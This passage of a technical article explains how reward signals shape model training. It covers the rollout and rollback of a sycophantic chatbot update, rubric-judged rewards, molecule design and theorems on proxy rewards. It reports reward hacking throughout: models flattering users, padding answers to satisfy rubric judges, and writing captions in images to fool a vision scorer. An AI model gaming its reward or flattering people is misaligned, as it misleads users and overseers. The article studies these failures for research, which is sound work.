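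A new reward signal can outweigh an old one that is still part of the reward. For example, suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and the total reward is the primary score plus w times the expected thumbs-up score.

| Answer | Primary score | Thumbs-up score | Total at w = 0.2 | Total at w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.86 | 1.04 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.68 | 1.22 |

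The frank answer has the higher primary score at every value of w, but once w passes 0.5, training favors flattery. This can happen without anyone removing the old reward or deciding that flattery is good. It is unknown whether the real weights behaved like this, because the post gives no weights and reports no run without the thumbs signal. The new use of memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

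Before OpenAI released the update, automated evaluations of behavior looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI had not told its expert testers to look for it. Some testers still reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable results and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

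The trial with users was weak evidence because, as with GenEval, the reward and the test overlapped. Both used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so flattery that got thumbs-up clicks in training would probably get them in the trial too. A different measure, such as checking whether the model agrees with false claims, would have been more likely to detect the problem.

The rollout started on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and required no retraining because that version still existed. The company has since said it will treat behavior and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the metrics look good.

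### Rewards written as rubrics

A rubric avoids some of the vagueness of a thumbs-up by listing what a good answer to a particular prompt should contain. Each criterion has a weight, and a second language model, the judge, decides whether the answer meets it. The reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

r = Σ_j w_j · c_j / Σ_j w_j

where w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt for medical and scientific questions. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and pitfalls to avoid 0.9.

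Suppose the prompt asks how to treat a minor burn, and the rubric has four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn under running water | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Says when to see a doctor | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Mentions pain relief | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Avoids recommending butter | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.69** | **0.66** |

Answer A recommends putting butter on a burn and still wins, because two further pieces of advice outweigh one mistake.

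Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, with the GRPO algorithm and compared rubrics with a simpler reward in which the judge rated each answer from 1 to 10. The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. It scored up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Using the same generic criteria for every prompt worked less well, because they missed what each question required.

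In the best method, the judge read the whole rubric and then gave one overall rating, which worked better than adding up fixed weights with the formula above. McAllister and colleagues found the opposite with images, where separate questions worked better than one question with several conditions. The tasks and judges were different, so a designer has good reason to try both methods.

The larger gain in this study, on HealthBench, is less certain. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, was the judge in both training and the HealthBench evaluation, so part of the improvement could come from answers that suit this judge. The multiple-choice test doesn't have that problem because its questions have known answers.

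A later study from the same company, Scale AI, makes this concern more serious. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a similar model with GPT-4o-mini as judge and then with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger judge that costs more to run. They checked the results with a panel of three newer models from different companies. At each checkpoint, they measured what share, by weight, of the criteria newly marked as met by the training judge was rejected by all three panel models. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% during medical training and from 63% to 75% during science training. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

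The most common error was accepting an answer that contained only one of the two things a criterion asked for. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but the weaker one made about seven times as many. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. Its training reward kept rising, so monitoring the reward would not have shown when to stop training.

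Replacing the judge did not fix the rubric itself. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the stronger judge and had the panel compare its answers with the base model's. When the panel judged by the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same panel judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the base model on 78.4%. Its ratings on a seven-point scale show what training had changed:

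| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something in the answer, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that the model met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and omission criteria that it met fell slightly. The answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. Listing the facts that an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way in which it could mislead or ramble.

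The study's three judges are language models, which might penalize long answers too heavily, and the researchers ran each setting only once. They also didn't train on a rubric with more weight on mistakes, so they haven't shown that the imbalance caused the decline. But all three judges agreed on the direction of the changes, and the effect is too large to dismiss. The result also casts some doubt on the earlier gains on HealthBench, whose rubrics put about three quarters of their weight on things an answer should include.

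Another small experiment, reported in *Autorubric* (2026), supports the same conclusion. The average rubric score on training prompts rose from 0.774 to 0.825 over three passes through the data and then declined. Style, phrasing and format improved most, while the model still failed some of the criteria about content and facts. The judge cost about $12 for the whole run, so cost is no longer much of an obstacle to trying a rubric.

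Rubric training can also bring back the sycophancy that OpenAI had to roll back. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists sycophancy, self-praise and excessive length among the ways models get higher scores from a rubric's judge. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that a single score, whether it comes from thumbs-up clicks or a rubric, can't distinguish everything people care about. A good answer and a bad one can therefore earn the same reward, and training drifts towards whichever is easier to produce.

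### Molecules and impossible molecules

Chemists can write a molecule as a string of characters. In the common SMILES notation, ethanol is CCO, for two carbon atoms and an oxygen atom, with the hydrogen left out. A model that writes text can learn to write such strings. Other generators, including some diffusion models, produce a graph with atoms as points and bonds as lines.

A reward for drug design usually combines several predictions, such as how strongly the molecule acts on a target protein, how well it dissolves in water and how easily a chemist could make it. The method of combining them can change which molecule gets the higher reward. Suppose one molecule scores 0.99 for activity, 0.02 for solubility and 0.90 for ease of synthesis, and another scores 0.60 for all three. The first has the higher average, 0.64 to 0.60, although it hardly dissolves. The second has the higher product,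 0.22 to 0.02, because one very low score makes the whole product low. Changing the reward can also serve harmful aims, as researchers showed in a published exercise by reversing a penalty for toxicity.

Most strings and graphs don't describe a molecule. Images mostly don't have this problem, because any grid of pixels is an image, and an aesthetics predictor will score it even if it shows only noise. The string C1CCCCC1 describes a ring of six carbon atoms, with the digits marking where the ring closes. Without the last digit, the ring never closes and the string is invalid. A graph in which a carbon atom has five ordinary bonds is also invalid. Such a structure has no solubility to measure, but a neural network trained to predict solubility from graphs may still return a number for it, possibly a high one.

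A designer can give impossible structures a reward of zero, but a batch containing only impossible structures then gives no training signal. Rewards based on real measurements can also require a laboratory experiment for each sample. DDPO needed tens of thousands of scores for images, and collecting that many would be impractical if a chemist had to make and test every sample.

### How SEIKO searches

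Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, designed a method called SEIKO for this situation. It assumes a base model that has learned what possible molecules look like. Each round has three steps:

1. The current model generates a batch of molecules, and the true reward function, which could be a laboratory test, scores them.
2. A reward model learns to predict these scores from all the data collected so far, together with an estimate of how uncertain it is about each molecule.
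3. The generator trains on the predicted score plus a bonus for uncertainty, without asking for any new true scores.

The bonus sends the search towards molecules unlike those already tested. One version trains several reward models on random resamplings of the data and uses the highest prediction. If most of them predict 0.6 for a molecule and one predicts 0.9, the molecule's reward is 0.9. This optimism would be dangerous with a fixed reward model, but in SEIKO the next round scores new samples from that region, and updating the reward model on those scores corrects predictions that were too high.

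On its own, however, the bonus would also attract the search to impossible structures, which are the least familiar of all. SEIKO therefore uses two KL penalties, one for moving away from the base model, with weight α, and one for moving away from the previous round's model, with weight β. The best distribution for round i is then

p_i(x) ∝ exp( (r̂(x) + ĝ(x)) / (α + β) ) · p_{i−1}(x)^{β/(α+β)} · p_base(x)^{α/(α+β)}

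where r̂ is the predicted reward and ĝ is the bonus. As with a single KL penalty, a structure that the base model never produces keeps a probability of zero as long as α is above zero. The guarantee is only as good as the base model. If the base model sometimes draws impossible molecules, SEIKO can too, and if it has never learned some useful family of molecules, SEIKO won't find them.

Uehara and colleagues tested SEIKO on drug-likeness, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely a molecule's basic properties, such as its size, resemble those of known drugs. Every method could use 10,000 scores, and SEIKO collected them in four rounds of 2,500. The researchers repeated each test ten times and also measured how much the molecules differed from one another.

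| Method | Drug-likeness | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| SEIKO, highest of several predictions | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| SEIKO, bonus from a formula | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Reward model trained once, then fixed | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Policy gradient with a KL penalty | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Guidance | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| SEIKO's rounds without the bonus or the penalty for leaving the previous model | 0.72 | 0.74 |

Collecting data in rounds was apparently not enough by itself. The stripped-down version in the last row did worse than a reward model trained once on samples from the base model, and its molecules were the most alike. SEIKO scored 0.16 higher than that version, so the bonus and the second penalty seem to account for most of the improvement, although the test doesn't separate their effects. The policy-gradient method was at a disadvantage here because it used each true score directly, while SEIKO could train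 on its own predictions without limit.

The same method worked on other outputs after the researchers replaced the base model and the reward. For variants of a fluorescent protein, SEIKO reached a predicted brightness of 3.87 using 2,000 scores, compared with 3.66 for the fixed reward model. For images, the better version of SEIKO reached a LAION aesthetic score of 8.17 using 15,360 scores, compared with 7.22 for the fixed reward model and 6.13 for the policy gradient.

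In this experiment, a trained network scored the molecules in place of laboratory tests, and even a perfect drug-likeness score wouldn't show that a molecule treats any disease. The results therefore support the claim that SEIKO finds high-scoring molecules with fewer queries to the network. A chemist would still have to test whether the molecules can be made and whether they do what the reward predicts.

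## How a reward affects properties it does not mention

A designer who trains a model to draw older faces usually has other goals that the age estimate doesn't measure, such as keeping the pictures in colour. The effect of training on colour depends on whether the reward omits colour or scores it incorrectly.

A reward is underspecified when it doesn't depend on some property the designer cares about, and misspecified when it gives high scores to samples the designer would reject. Suppose the reward is the estimated age of a face, and the designer wants colour portraits. To find out whether the reward has either problem, the designer can convert a colour portrait to greyscale and score it again. If the score stays the same, the reward is underspecified, and an old face can score equally high in colour or greyscale. If the score rises, the reward is misspecified because it favours the greyscale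 version.

Whether a reward is misspecified can depend on what the designer wants. A reward for small files suits a designer who only wants small files, but it is misspecified for one who also wants scenery.

Usage of these terms also varies. *Be Considerate* (2021) calls objectives underspecified when they neglect side effects, which matches the meaning here. Wang and colleagues call a reward misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the designer's order of preference. Their definition also covers underspecified rewards, since a tie between colour and greyscale loses that order. The two cases are worth separating because they behave differently under strong optimisation.

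### The covariance rule

Under a KL penalty, the best distribution is p(x) ∝ p_base(x) · exp(r(x)/β). Write λ for 1/β, so that λ = 0 gives the base model and a larger λ means stronger optimisation. Let a(x) be any property of a picture, for example 1 for greyscale and 0 for colour. Its average is

E_λ[a] = Σ p_base(x) · a(x) · exp(λr(x)) / Σ p_base(x) · exp(λr(x))

Differentiating with respect to λ brings down a factor of r in both sums, and the quotient rule gives

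d/dλ E_λ[a] = E_λ[a · r] − E_λ[a] · E_λ[r] = Cov_λ(a, r)

The covariance between a property a and the reward is positive when pictures with more of the property tend to score higher, and negative when they tend to score lower. If the two are correlated in the model's own pictures, a changes along with the reward, even if the reward function does not mention it.

For a yes-or-no property, the covariance equals the share of pictures that currently have the property multiplied by the difference in average score (pictures with the property minus all pictures). So greyscale pictures become more common as long as they score above average. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) gives this covariance rule in an equivalent form.

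The rule also explains why a rising training score is poor evidence of success. When a = r, the rate of change is the variance of the reward, which is never negative, so the average reward never falls as λ grows. If a is instead the designer's valuation of each picture, the rate is the covariance of that valuation with the reward. This can change sign as λ grows, so the average valuation can fall while the average reward rises.

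Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a version for the whole change instead of its rate. They wanted to know when training on human preferences makes a language model agree more with users' false beliefs. In this section's notation (they write β for what is λ here), their result is

E_λ[a] − E_base[a] = Cov_base(a, exp(λr)) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(λr) over the base model's samples. Everything on the right comes from the base model, so a designer could in principle estimate a side effect by scoring base samples before any training. For a yes-or-no property with share s, the change is also proportional to s(1 − s). A model that almost never agrees with a false belief gives mild optimisation very little to amplify.

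For small λ, the change is roughly λ times the covariance in the base model. Extrapolating from a small λ, or from a check early in training, is risky because exp(λr) gives more and more weight to the highest scores. Suppose 10% of a model's portraits are paintings and the rest are photographs. Every photograph scores 1, while 95% of the paintings score 0 and the other 5% score 2. Paintings score worse on average, and their share falls to about 5% at β = 1, but it rises to 23% at β = 0.25 and 99% at β = 0.1.

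Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for generating N samples and keeping the best one, with a power of each sample's rank replacing exp(λr). Selecting among samples from an unchanged model therefore has similar side effects.

### Four kinds of portrait

Suppose a base model, asked for a portrait, produces these four kinds:

| | Colour | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 50% | 5% |
| Old | 30% | 15% |

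The reward is 1 for an old face and 0 for a young one, whether or not the image is in colour. Greyscale images are more common among the old faces, perhaps because many photographs of old people in the training data are themselves old.

In the base model, greyscale portraits score 0.75 on average and all portraits score 0.45. The covariance is 0.20 × (0.75 − 0.45) = 0.06, so the share of greyscale portraits should rise. At β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the weight of each old portrait by e², or about 7.4. This raises old faces from 45% to 86% of the output and greyscale portraits from 20% to 30%. If greyscale had been equally common among young and old faces, the covariance would have been zero and the greyscale share would have stayed at 20% for every β.

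Now suppose the age estimator mistakenly adds 0.3 to the score of any greyscale picture. The table compares the two rewards. "Wanted" means old and in colour.

| | Greyscale, correct reward | Wanted, correct reward | Greyscale, mistaken reward | Wanted, mistaken reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| β = 1 | 26% | 46% | 32% | 42% |
| β = 0.5 | 30% | 57% | 44% | 46% |
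| β = 0.25 | 33% | 65% | 62% | 37% |
| β = 0.1 | 33% | 67% | 91% | 9% |
| β close to 0 | 33% | 67% | 100% | 0% |

With the correct reward, the share of greyscale pictures levels off at 33%, the same as among the base model's portraits of old people. Once nearly every face is old, almost all pictures have the same score, so the score no longer covaries with other properties and training stops changing them.

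With the mistaken reward, the ratio of greyscale to colour among old faces is multiplied by exp(0.3/β), which grows without limit as β falls. A smaller error has the same effect at a lower β. An error of 0.3 makes old greyscale portraits as common as old colour ones at β = 0.43, and an error of 0.01 does so at β = 0.014. As β falls, the share of wanted pictures peaks near β = 0.5 and then drops, while the average training reward keeps rising towards 1.3. The mistaken reward looks slightly better by the designer's main criterion, since at β = 0.5 it gives 88% old faces and the correct reward gives 86%.

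A reward model with a low average error can still badly distort the output. According to Uehara and colleagues, the usual guarantee for a learned reward limits its mean squared error on data like the base model's. Suppose all pictures deserve the same score, and the reward model scores them correctly except for one in 10,000, which it overrates by three points. Its mean squared error is 0.0009. At β = 0.25, training multiplies the probability of the overrated pictures, relative to the others, by e¹², or about 163,000, so they make up 94% of the output.

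The 33% limit applies only when many pictures tie for the top score, as they do with a pass-or-fail reward or one that scores all ages in a band, such as 67 to 73, equally. If the reward is the estimated age, lowering β concentrates the output on the single highest-scoring face, so the share of greyscale pictures ends at 0% or 100%, even with a perfect estimator. The effect of an underspecified reward on other properties is therefore mild only if many different pictures can get the top score.

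### How real training departs from the formula

The formula describes the optimum for each prompt separately, so it leaves out side effects that spread to other prompts through the shared weights. Most runs also end before they reach the optimum. Stopping early often has an effect similar to a larger β, with smaller side effects than the formula predicts for the β the designer chose.

Policy-gradient updates are noisy, and McAllister and colleagues point out that the noise also changes properties the reward ignores. The covariance rule doesn't predict these changes. Pretraining would correct such drift because its loss has a single optimum, determined by the training data. A reward doesn't correct drift in properties that leave the score unchanged, so a model can pass through one image style after another. If the random changes are independent, 100 updates move the model about ten times as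 far as one update, while 100 equal updates in the same direction move it 100 times as far. Repeating the run with new random numbers should reproduce a covariance effect, but drift would probably take the model somewhere else.

The model can also collapse onto a few samples. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) separates two changes that make a model's output less varied. Ordinary learning moves probability from failures to successes, while collapse reduces variety among the successes. The paper measures collapse by the effective number of kinds, exp(H), where H is the entropy of the mix of successful outputs. In the example, old portraits are two thirds colour and one third greyscale, which gives 1.89 effective kinds. The formula keeps that number at 1.89 for every β under the correct reward, but under the mistaken reward it falls to 1.36 at β = 0.1.

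In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) explains why real models may narrow even when a pass-or-fail reward is correct. He proves that as β approaches zero, the optimum becomes the base model restricted to its successes, which gives the 33%. With no penalty, every mix of successes earns the same average reward, so a model that repeatedly draws a single old face earns the same reward as one that keeps the original variety.

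A small penalty also protects less than it seems to, because a network can only approximate the ideal distribution, and when β is small, reducing failures counts for more than preserving the mix of valid outputs. In Dymetman's example, three of the five possible outputs are valid. One candidate model is valid 93% of the time and keeps the three valid outputs in their original proportions. Another is valid 98% of the time but produces the same output 88% of the time. With his numbers, the second model scores higher once β is below about 0.064. He shows this only in toy models, but it fits the loss of variety that others have measured in language models trained on pass-or-fail rewards.

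*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the objective itself causes the collapse and that the KL penalty only opposes it. A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose a generator has one adjustable number for each of the four kinds of portrait, and each kind's share is proportional to the exponential of its number. It is trained with the correct age reward and no penalty, following the exact gradient. The gradient for each kind is proportional to how often the model draws it, so old colour portraits gain faster than old greyscale ones. The greyscale share first rises to about 23%, then falls to 9% by the time 98% of the faces are old. The penalised formula gives 33%, so here it is wrong even about the direction of the change. A real network has no separate number for each kind, and this calculation does not predict results for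 images, but it is a reason to trust the covariance rule less for runs without a penalty.

### Objectives that ignore most of the world

Researchers worried about properties that a reward leaves out well before they used rewards to train image generators. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) describe a robot that has to carry a box across a room with a vase in its path. If the reward depends only on moving the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. Penalising broken vases doesn't solve the general problem, because the room contains many other breakable things and nobody can list them all. The researchers argue that specifying an objective for one aspect of a large environment implies indifference to the rest. They distinguish this from reward hacking, where an easy trick satisfies the written objective but defeats its purpose, as when a cleaning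 robot covers a mess instead of removing it.

The argument about lists also applies to pictures, since a portrait has more properties than anyone could write reward terms for. The robot's reason for breaking the vase applies only to some side effects in pictures. The robot knocks the vase over because this gets the box across the room faster, which helps it earn its reward. Similarly, a model rewarded for small files removes backgrounds because this makes the files smaller. But in the portrait example with the correct reward, removing colour earns no reward. Greyscale increases because the base model already produced it more often with old faces, and a different base model could have produced the opposite side effect from the same reward.

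Amodei and colleagues also expect side effects to be harmful on average, because the existing state of the world may reflect what people want. For an image generator, the existing state is the base model's output. This output partly reflects what people want, since photographers discard many of their failures, but it also includes blurry snapshots and, in Stable Diffusion's case, images of programmers who are nearly all men. Some side effects of training are therefore improvements. *Be Considerate* adds that the same effect can be good for one party and bad for another, as when training for aesthetic quality turns photographs of animals into drawings.

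### Proxies that omit something of value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a theorem about this concern. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, and a robot receives a proxy that includes only some of them. In their example of a website that recommends content, the person values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and total value is the sum of the four. Limited space and attention force trade-offs, which the model represents by limiting the sum of the four values' squares to at most 100.

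Suppose the numbers start at 2, 2, 6 and 6, for a total of 16, and the proxy covers only the first two, revenue and engagement. Optimisation might pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, which has the highest possible total, 20, before ending at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0. The proxy would then have risen from 4 to 14.1, but the total would have fallen from 16 to 14.1.

Their main theorem says that the true value can fall below any level at all. It needs strong assumptions:

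- More of every attribute is always better.
- The attributes compete for a shared resource, so at the limit one can grow only if another shrinks.
- Going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall to a sufficiently low level.
- The robot pushes the proxy all the way to its highest possible value.

Diminishing returns are one common reason the third assumption holds. The first units of revenue may be worth a loss of diversity, but each additional unit is worth less.

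The assumption about competition often doesn't hold for image generators. Age and colour don't draw on a common resource, because a portrait can be both old and colourful. This is why greyscale stopped at 33% under the correct reward, whereas the theorem predicts that colour would fall to its minimum. File size fits the assumption better, because detail uses bytes and making a file smaller means removing something that uses them. Properties of text can also compete. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, answers became less concise as they covered more points.

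The assumption about how far an attribute can fall is also doubtful for pictures. The user can usually delete a bad picture, so most failures lose them little more than the value of a good one. The theorem also describes the end of unlimited optimisation, while a KL penalty or early stopping keeps training from going that far. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a proxy can help near the starting point if it contains the attributes the person currently values most relative to the resources they use, and if the robot sacrifices other attributes only when this helps the proxy. For image generators, the theorem gives reason to expect early gains and later losses where properties actually compete, but not unlimited harm.

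### When no hack is possible

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when a proxy reward is completely safe to increase. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if switching from one possible policy to another can raise the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward. Otherwise, the proxy is unhackable.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, meaning that increasing the proxy reward never lowers the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much to the owner. The paper's intuition is that a proxy can safely leave out details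 if, together, they matter no more than any single detail it keeps.

That intuition works for the robot because it chooses from eight fixed plans, but it fails for a generator, which can mix outputs in any proportion. Suppose a designer values an old face at 1 and colour at 0.5, and the proxy covers only age. Every old portrait is then worth more than every young one. But if a model goes from 60% old faces, with every portrait in colour, to 70% old faces, with every portrait in greyscale, the proxy rises from 0.6 to 0.7 while the true value falls from 1.1 to 0.7.

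Even a reward that ranks every picture correctly can be hacked. Suppose a designer values three pictures at 0, 1 and 3, and the reward scores them 0, 2 and 3. A model that draws the worst and best pictures equally often averages 1.5 in both reward and true value. A model that always draws the middle picture has a higher reward, 2, but a lower true value, 1. Therefore, even a perfect result on a short test with sorted images can't prove that a reward is safe.

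Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy reward is nearly always hackable, meaning that some change of policy raises it while lowering the true reward. If the available policies include every small variation on some policy, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all of those policies identically or one of the rewards is constant. An average reward is a linear function of how often each outcome occurs, so unless the two functions increase in exactly the same direction, some small change raises one and lowers the other. For any finite list of policies that behave differently, however, some unhackable proxy with a different ranking always exists.

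An image network may not strictly meet the condition, because it can't produce every distribution over images. But if training can shift the shares of the four kinds of portrait independently, even slightly, the theorem still applies to any pair of rewards that depend only on those kinds. Almost every practical reward for images is therefore hackable.

This finding shows only that some harmful change exists, not that training will find it. In the example with three pictures, fully optimising the proxy leads to the picture that the designer also considers best. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, and say that hacking has so far usually been avoidable in practice.

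*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a definition that suits fine-tuning better because it uses the base model for comparison. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the base model's behaviour, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy makes the true reward lower than it was for the base model. For a designer who wants old portraits in colour, the mistaken age reward correlates in this way. Hacking then begins below β = 0.2, where the share of wanted pictures drops under the original 30%. The share starts falling once β drops below about 0.5, so a designer who waits for hacking in this sense has already lost a third of the best result.

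## Side effects measured in image models

Few of the researchers who found side effects in image models scored the same picture with and without the changed property, so readers often have to infer the cause from how the side effect appeared. The studies of deformed objects, race and unattractive pictures did compare scores for matched images, so their explanations are better supported.

### Changes of style

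When Black and colleagues used LLaVA to reward agreement with prompts such as "a bear washing dishes", nearly all the pictures became more cartoon-like. The researchers suggest two explanations but test neither. Animals washing dishes may usually be drawings in the base model's training data, so most of its pictures that match the prompt are drawings too. Or LLaVA may recognise the content of a simple cartoon more easily than that of a photograph.

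If the training data is responsible for the cartoon style, the reward is underspecified. A photograph of a bear washing dishes would score as well as a cartoon of one, but the model rarely makes such a photograph. If LLaVA is responsible, the reward is misspecified for anyone who wants photographs, because a cartoon scores higher than a photograph of the same thing. A designer could test which explanation is right by redrawing some photographs as cartoons and comparing the scores.

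Chance could also have produced the cartoons, since DDPO's updates are noisy and noise can change a model's style. McAllister and colleagues saw something like this with *Flow-GRPO*. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for up to 1,000 rounds on PickScore combined with a question about whether the picture matches the prompt. After 670 rounds, and again after 1,000, the model drew most prompts as simple cartoons, but the style kept changing during training. A reward that consistently favoured cartoons would presumably have kept the model drawing them.

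Grid-like patterns came and went in the same way. Images for almost every prompt had vertical stripes after 600 rounds and strong horizontal ones after 830, but the horizontal stripes had disappeared five rounds later. McAllister and colleagues conclude that the reward probably penalises the stripes, but only weakly. On that reading, the reward is neither underspecified nor misspecified about stripes, but noise in the updates sometimes outweighs the penalty.

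### The paired-image update

McAllister and colleagues replaced the noisy updates of *Flow-GRPO* with an update based on the difference between two finished pictures:

1. The model makes two pictures from the same prompt and the same starting noise. At each of the 40 steps, the sampler swaps roughly 0.25% of the remaining noise for fresh noise, so the pictures share a layout but differ in their details.
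2. The reward function scores both pictures.
3. Training bends the velocity, at every step of both paths, so that the finished picture moves in the direction

ΔR · Δx / ‖Δx‖²

Here Δx is the second picture minus the first, ΔR is the second score minus the first, and ‖Δx‖ is the typical size of the difference per pixel. Pictures that differ more also tend to differ more in score, so without the division, the size of the difference between the pictures would count twice.

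Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.4 in the first picture and 0.6 in the second, and the pictures score 20 and 22. The product ΔR · Δx is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, so training brightens the pixel. If the pictures swap places, the product is still −2 × −0.2 = 0.4, so the update always points from the worse picture to the better one.

The method assumes that pushing a half-finished picture in some direction moves the finished picture in roughly the same direction. McAllister and colleagues acknowledge that counterexamples exist, but many image-editing methods rely on the same assumption. For example, someone can add a green blob to a noisy picture and let the model turn it into a tree. The update also includes irrelevant changes, because the better picture of a pair may happen to have a bluer sky.

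The researchers never saw the stripes with the paired update, even in equally long runs, and they report a clear drift of style only for *Flow-GRPO*. This is probably partly because the paired update learns faster. It needed about 70 rounds to reach the reward that *Flow-GRPO* had after 830, so it had far less time to drift before reaching that reward.

This is good evidence that side effects depend on the algorithm as well as the reward, since both runs used the same reward and base model. It is weaker evidence about which part of the algorithm matters, because the two methods also use different samplers. McAllister and colleagues argue that *Flow-GRPO*'s sampler adds badly proportioned amounts of noise. When they replaced only that sampler with the new one, *Flow-GRPO*'s prompt-agreement score after 200 rounds rose from 71.1 to 76.7, but they don't report whether the stripes disappeared.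 They also switched off the KL penalty in these runs so that it wouldn't hide differences between the algorithms. A developer who keeps the penalty may see less drift.

With the paired update, image quality peaked at around 200 rounds. After that, the colours became steadily more saturated and the pictures more alike. Random drift would be unlikely to push colour in one direction for hundreds of rounds, so part of the reward probably rises with saturation. That part is probably not PickScore, which began to fall once the colours were extreme. The remaining candidate is the question about the prompt, which the model Qwen answers, but nobody has checked whether Qwen gives higher scores to saturated versions of the same picture.

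Variety fell under all three rewards that the researchers tried, fastest with PickScore and slowest with the prompt question alone. At equal levels of reward, the two algorithms had lost about the same amount of variety. A score for a single picture can't specify how varied a set of pictures should be, and a less noisy algorithm doesn't change that.

### Lost content and tricks on the scorer

Some side effects raise the score directly. When Black and colleagues trained a model for long enough with a reward for large image files, the animals disappeared and the model produced only high-frequency noise. Noise takes more bytes to store than fur does, so replacing any remaining part of an animal with noise increases the reward. For a designer who wants large files of animals, the reward is misspecified, because it ranks pure noise above every picture of an animal. The early stages of such a run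 can look harmless, since a picture can gain sharp edges and fine texture while the animal remains recognisable.

A less predictable failure occurred when they trained a model on prompts that asked for a number of animals. The reward again came from LLaVA's description of the picture. The model learned to write the number in the picture, which was an easier way to change the description than drawing the right number of animals. One image shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas".

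Researchers call this a typographic attack: text in a picture misleads a vision model about what the picture shows. Here the attack arose from ordinary training rather than by design. The base model was poor at writing, but the text only had to be clear enough to influence LLaVA. Some early pictures presumably contained letter-like marks that brought LLaVA's description closer to the prompt, and training reinforced those marks.

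The reward is misspecified here as well, since eight turtles with a caption can outscore eight turtles without one. But this error comes from LLaVA, whereas the file-size reward was computed exactly as specified. A designer can work out in advance that noise makes large files, but would need to know a vision-language model's weaknesses to predict that it will treat a misspelled caption as evidence of what an image shows. Both failures are obvious from the images.

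### Deformed objects

To find side effects that several rewards share, Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro on each of their rewards for about 3,000 steps and tracked eight automatic scores. Training with the detector Grounding DINO or with ORM, which judges prompt agreement, improved the reward being trained on but lowered scores for human preference, aesthetics and image quality. Training with the preference model HPS raised preference and aesthetic scores but lowered agreement with the prompt. The plots for HPS stop after 1,200 steps because the scores began to collapse soon afterwards.

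PickScore and two other general scores did not rise consistently under any of the rewards. Hong and colleagues regard this as direct evidence of reward hacking. That seems too strong for the detector reward, which does not specify how beautiful an image should be. The automatic scores also conflict with GPT-4o's grades for aesthetic quality, which were higher for the detector-trained model than for the base model. At least one of these measures must misrepresent how the pictures changed.

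They found images with broken structure whichever reward they used, and also when they combined HPS with the detector. Their examples include warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

It is less clear that training caused the defects. If a model drew warped rackets both before and after training, it failed to improve, which is different from learning a trick. The paper's supplementary results help here because they include "faithfulness", a measure from another benchmark, EvalAlign, of how well a picture's content matches reality. The table shows faithfulness next to GPT-4o's realism grades for the one- and seven-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro.

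| Reward used in training | Realism, 1B | Realism, 7B | Faithfulness, 1B | Faithfulness, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.355 | 0.547 | 0.764 | 0.869 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.475 | 0.757 | 0.854 |
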